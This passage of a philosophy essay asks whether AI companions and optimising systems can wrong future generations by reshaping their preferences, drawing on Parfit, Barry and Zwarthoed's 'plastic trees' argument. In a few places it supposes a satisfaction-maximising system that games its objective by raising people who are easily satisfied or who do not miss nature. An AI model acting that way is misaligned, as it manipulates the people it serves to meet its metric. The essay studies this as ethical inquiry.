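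### Comparing generations

Researchers who can't compare Mia with herself can compare whole generations. They might survey 20-year-olds in regions that adopted an AI companion early and in similar regions that adopted it late. If the average preference for solitude was 7 in the first group and 4 in the second, the companion would have raised the generation's average by 3. Researchers could conclude this without claiming that any individual's preference had changed.

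Such a comparison can't fully separate individual change from population change. In Brazil, Globo reduced births most among poorer women, so a generation born where it arrived early would include fewer people from poor families even if the programmes had no effect on any child. An effect of that size distorts the comparison only slightly. Suppose 500 children from poorer families average 4 on some preference and 500 from richer families average 6. If births in the poorer families fall by a tenth, the overall average rises only from 5 to 5.05.

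Comparing generations also lets us say that one outcome is worse than another. Many philosophers respond to Parfit by giving up the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone, and judge outcomes regardless of who is in them. On that view, depletion is wrong because the later generations are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. When two possible generations are the same size, comparing them by average or by total gives the same ranking. When the sizes differ, the rankings can differ too, so we again have to choose between the two rules, with the same problems that arose for the planning assistant. And if the comparison uses satisfaction, a system can get a better result by raising a generation that is easily satisfied.

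### Judging the motive

Some philosophers instead explain what is wrong in such cases by the chooser's reasons, attitudes and intentions. A company might, for example, encourage parents to raise undemanding children because undemanding users will be cheaper to serve. On this view, we can object to the company's motive without finding a particular child who would have been better off otherwise.

This reply suits cases in which somebody influences future people for gain. Ward and colleagues' test of intention would help identify these cases. If the company would not have run the same campaign had the next generation been going to be undemanding anyway, then making them undemanding was at least part of the reason for it.

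But it applies much less to accidents, which look more likely at present. Nobody has shown that Globo set out to shrink Brazilian families, and the objective of a feed with a 60-day reward doesn't involve the next generation. A broader version could also rule out carelessness, such as a company putting a companion into millions of homes without ever checking how it affected the way parents raised their children. That would be a reasonable standard for companies, but somebody would still have to specify which effects on children they should have looked for.

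### Content with plastic trees

Writers on environmental ethics have long argued about whether we can criticize the preferences themselves. In 1973 Martin Krieger asked what was wrong with plastic trees and guessed "very little". He argued that people's experience of nature depends on their society, so artificial trees could give most of them the feeling they wanted. The political philosopher Brian Barry later imagined people walking on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead. They might be satisfied, but he thought that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they didn't miss real grass, trees and birds.

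Zwarthoed, in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, sets up the example so that nothing else is wrong. Technology does everything for human survival that plants and animals do now, people are as well off as prosperous Westerners are today, and their preferences have adapted to what they have. A system that maximized their satisfaction would have nothing to improve. If it could achieve the same satisfaction either by preserving forests or by raising people who didn't care about them, it would choose whichever cost less.

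People may not be so adaptable. Some psychologists think humans have an inborn attraction to living things. If so, plastic trees would never fully satisfy them. Zwarthoed reports that the evidence so far supports inborn fears of nature more than an inborn attraction to it, and that culture and education shape how much people want contact with nature.

Barry preferred to leave our descendants' options open, much as Feinberg's principle does for a child. People today disagree about what a good life is, and he thought it would be presumptuous and unfair to choose one for our descendants and leave them only what it requires. Zwarthoed points out that this needs more detail, because a world without a certain songbird but with a vaccine against the common cold has lost one option and gained another. Counting options would treat the choice of whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower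 as equal to the choice of a career. Valuing a set of options by the one people like best would make preference satisfaction the standard again, and people raised with plastic trees may like those best.

Her own answer draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that options must be varied enough for people to use the physical, emotional, imaginative and intellectual capacities they have an innate drive to use. She argues that contact with living things exercises these capacities in ways that other surroundings don't. By the same standard, a generation that could choose among ten thousand agreeable AI companions might still have too little variety if none of them required patience or forgiveness.

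Zwarthoed sets the non-identity problem aside, but a standard like hers works fairly well despite it, because researchers in 2070 could examine what 20-year-olds are able to do and what choices they have without knowing who would have been alive under another policy. It is harder to be sure that the standard isn't just our own taste, since someone in 1850 might have thought that city dwellers who didn't miss horses had been badly harmed.
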